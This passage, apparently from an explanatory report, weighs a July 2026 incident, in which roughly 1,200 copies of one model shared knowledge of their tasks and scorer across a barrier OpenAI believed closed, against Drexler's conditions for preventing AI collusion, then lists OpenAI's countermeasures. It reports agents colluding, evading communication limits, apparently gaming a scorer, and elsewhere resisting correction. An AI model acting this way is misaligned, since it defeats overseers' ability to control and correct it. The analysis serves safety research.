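Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could safely use AI systems they do not trust by having several of them propose and criticise answers. The usual objection is that the systems would collude. Drexler replied that collusion depends on circumstances that designers control. He repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion, at most one of which held for the agents in the July incident.

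| Condition that disrupts collusion | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| There are many actors | Met, with about 1,200 on the board |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Not met: some refused and the rest carried on |
| Actors differ in history and have opposed objectives | Not met: nearly all were copies of one model with similar tasks |
| Information flows only through limited channels | Intended by OpenAI, but not met |
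| Each actor makes a single decision and sees little of the others | Not met: many ran for days and read each other's posts |
| Actors do not share knowledge of their circumstances | Not met: they pooled what they knew about the tasks and the scorer |

The incident therefore shows what can happen when Drexler's conditions are absent, and does not refute his argument. It also shows that the conditions depend on one another. Having many actors makes collusion harder only if all of them have to take part, because if a few hundred are enough, additional agents just provide more labour.

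The July incident casts more doubt on his claim that the conditions are practical. He considers it natural for designers to use varied systems and limit how they communicate. OpenAI tried to stop its agents from communicating and failed twice. The test could not use varied systems, because measuring one model means running many copies of it. Orchestrators that send subtasks to copies of one model, as many commercial systems do, also fail the diversity condition.

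Some of Drexler's critics hold that sufficiently capable systems will cooperate whenever they can all gain by it, however carefully people arrange their circumstances. The July incident gives this view some support, since agents cooperated across a barrier that OpenAI believed was closed. But Drexler's proposal centres on giving agents reasons to oppose each other, and nobody had done that here. The debate experiments came closer to testing his proposal, and in them a critic rewarded for exposing mistakes did help.

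Agents that refuse also need a way to report what they see. Drexler counts on a single critic being able to spoil a conspiracy, but a critic can do this only if it has someone to tell. In July, a few agents considered reporting and found no obvious way to do it. One that wanted a leaked private key contained sent its urgent request to the board.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the internal model, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and began to rebuild its test environments so that a breach of one service would not give access to others. It now requires automated monitoring of reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also writing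 clearer rules about who must be told about early signs like those in May.

These measures mostly address the shared service and the missing safeguards. To address the broken tasks, OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for reporting that a task is impossible or for stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task when other agents try to persuade them to do something else.

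This last change is the hardest to get right, because OpenAI still wants its models to work in teams. Anderson describes the opposite danger, that agents holding too firmly to their own goals may fight other agents or resist correction, as Anthropic's agents did when the company gave three copies conflicting instructions for one program. The new training will also change how the models treat one another, so the measurements from July will not apply to the retrained agents.
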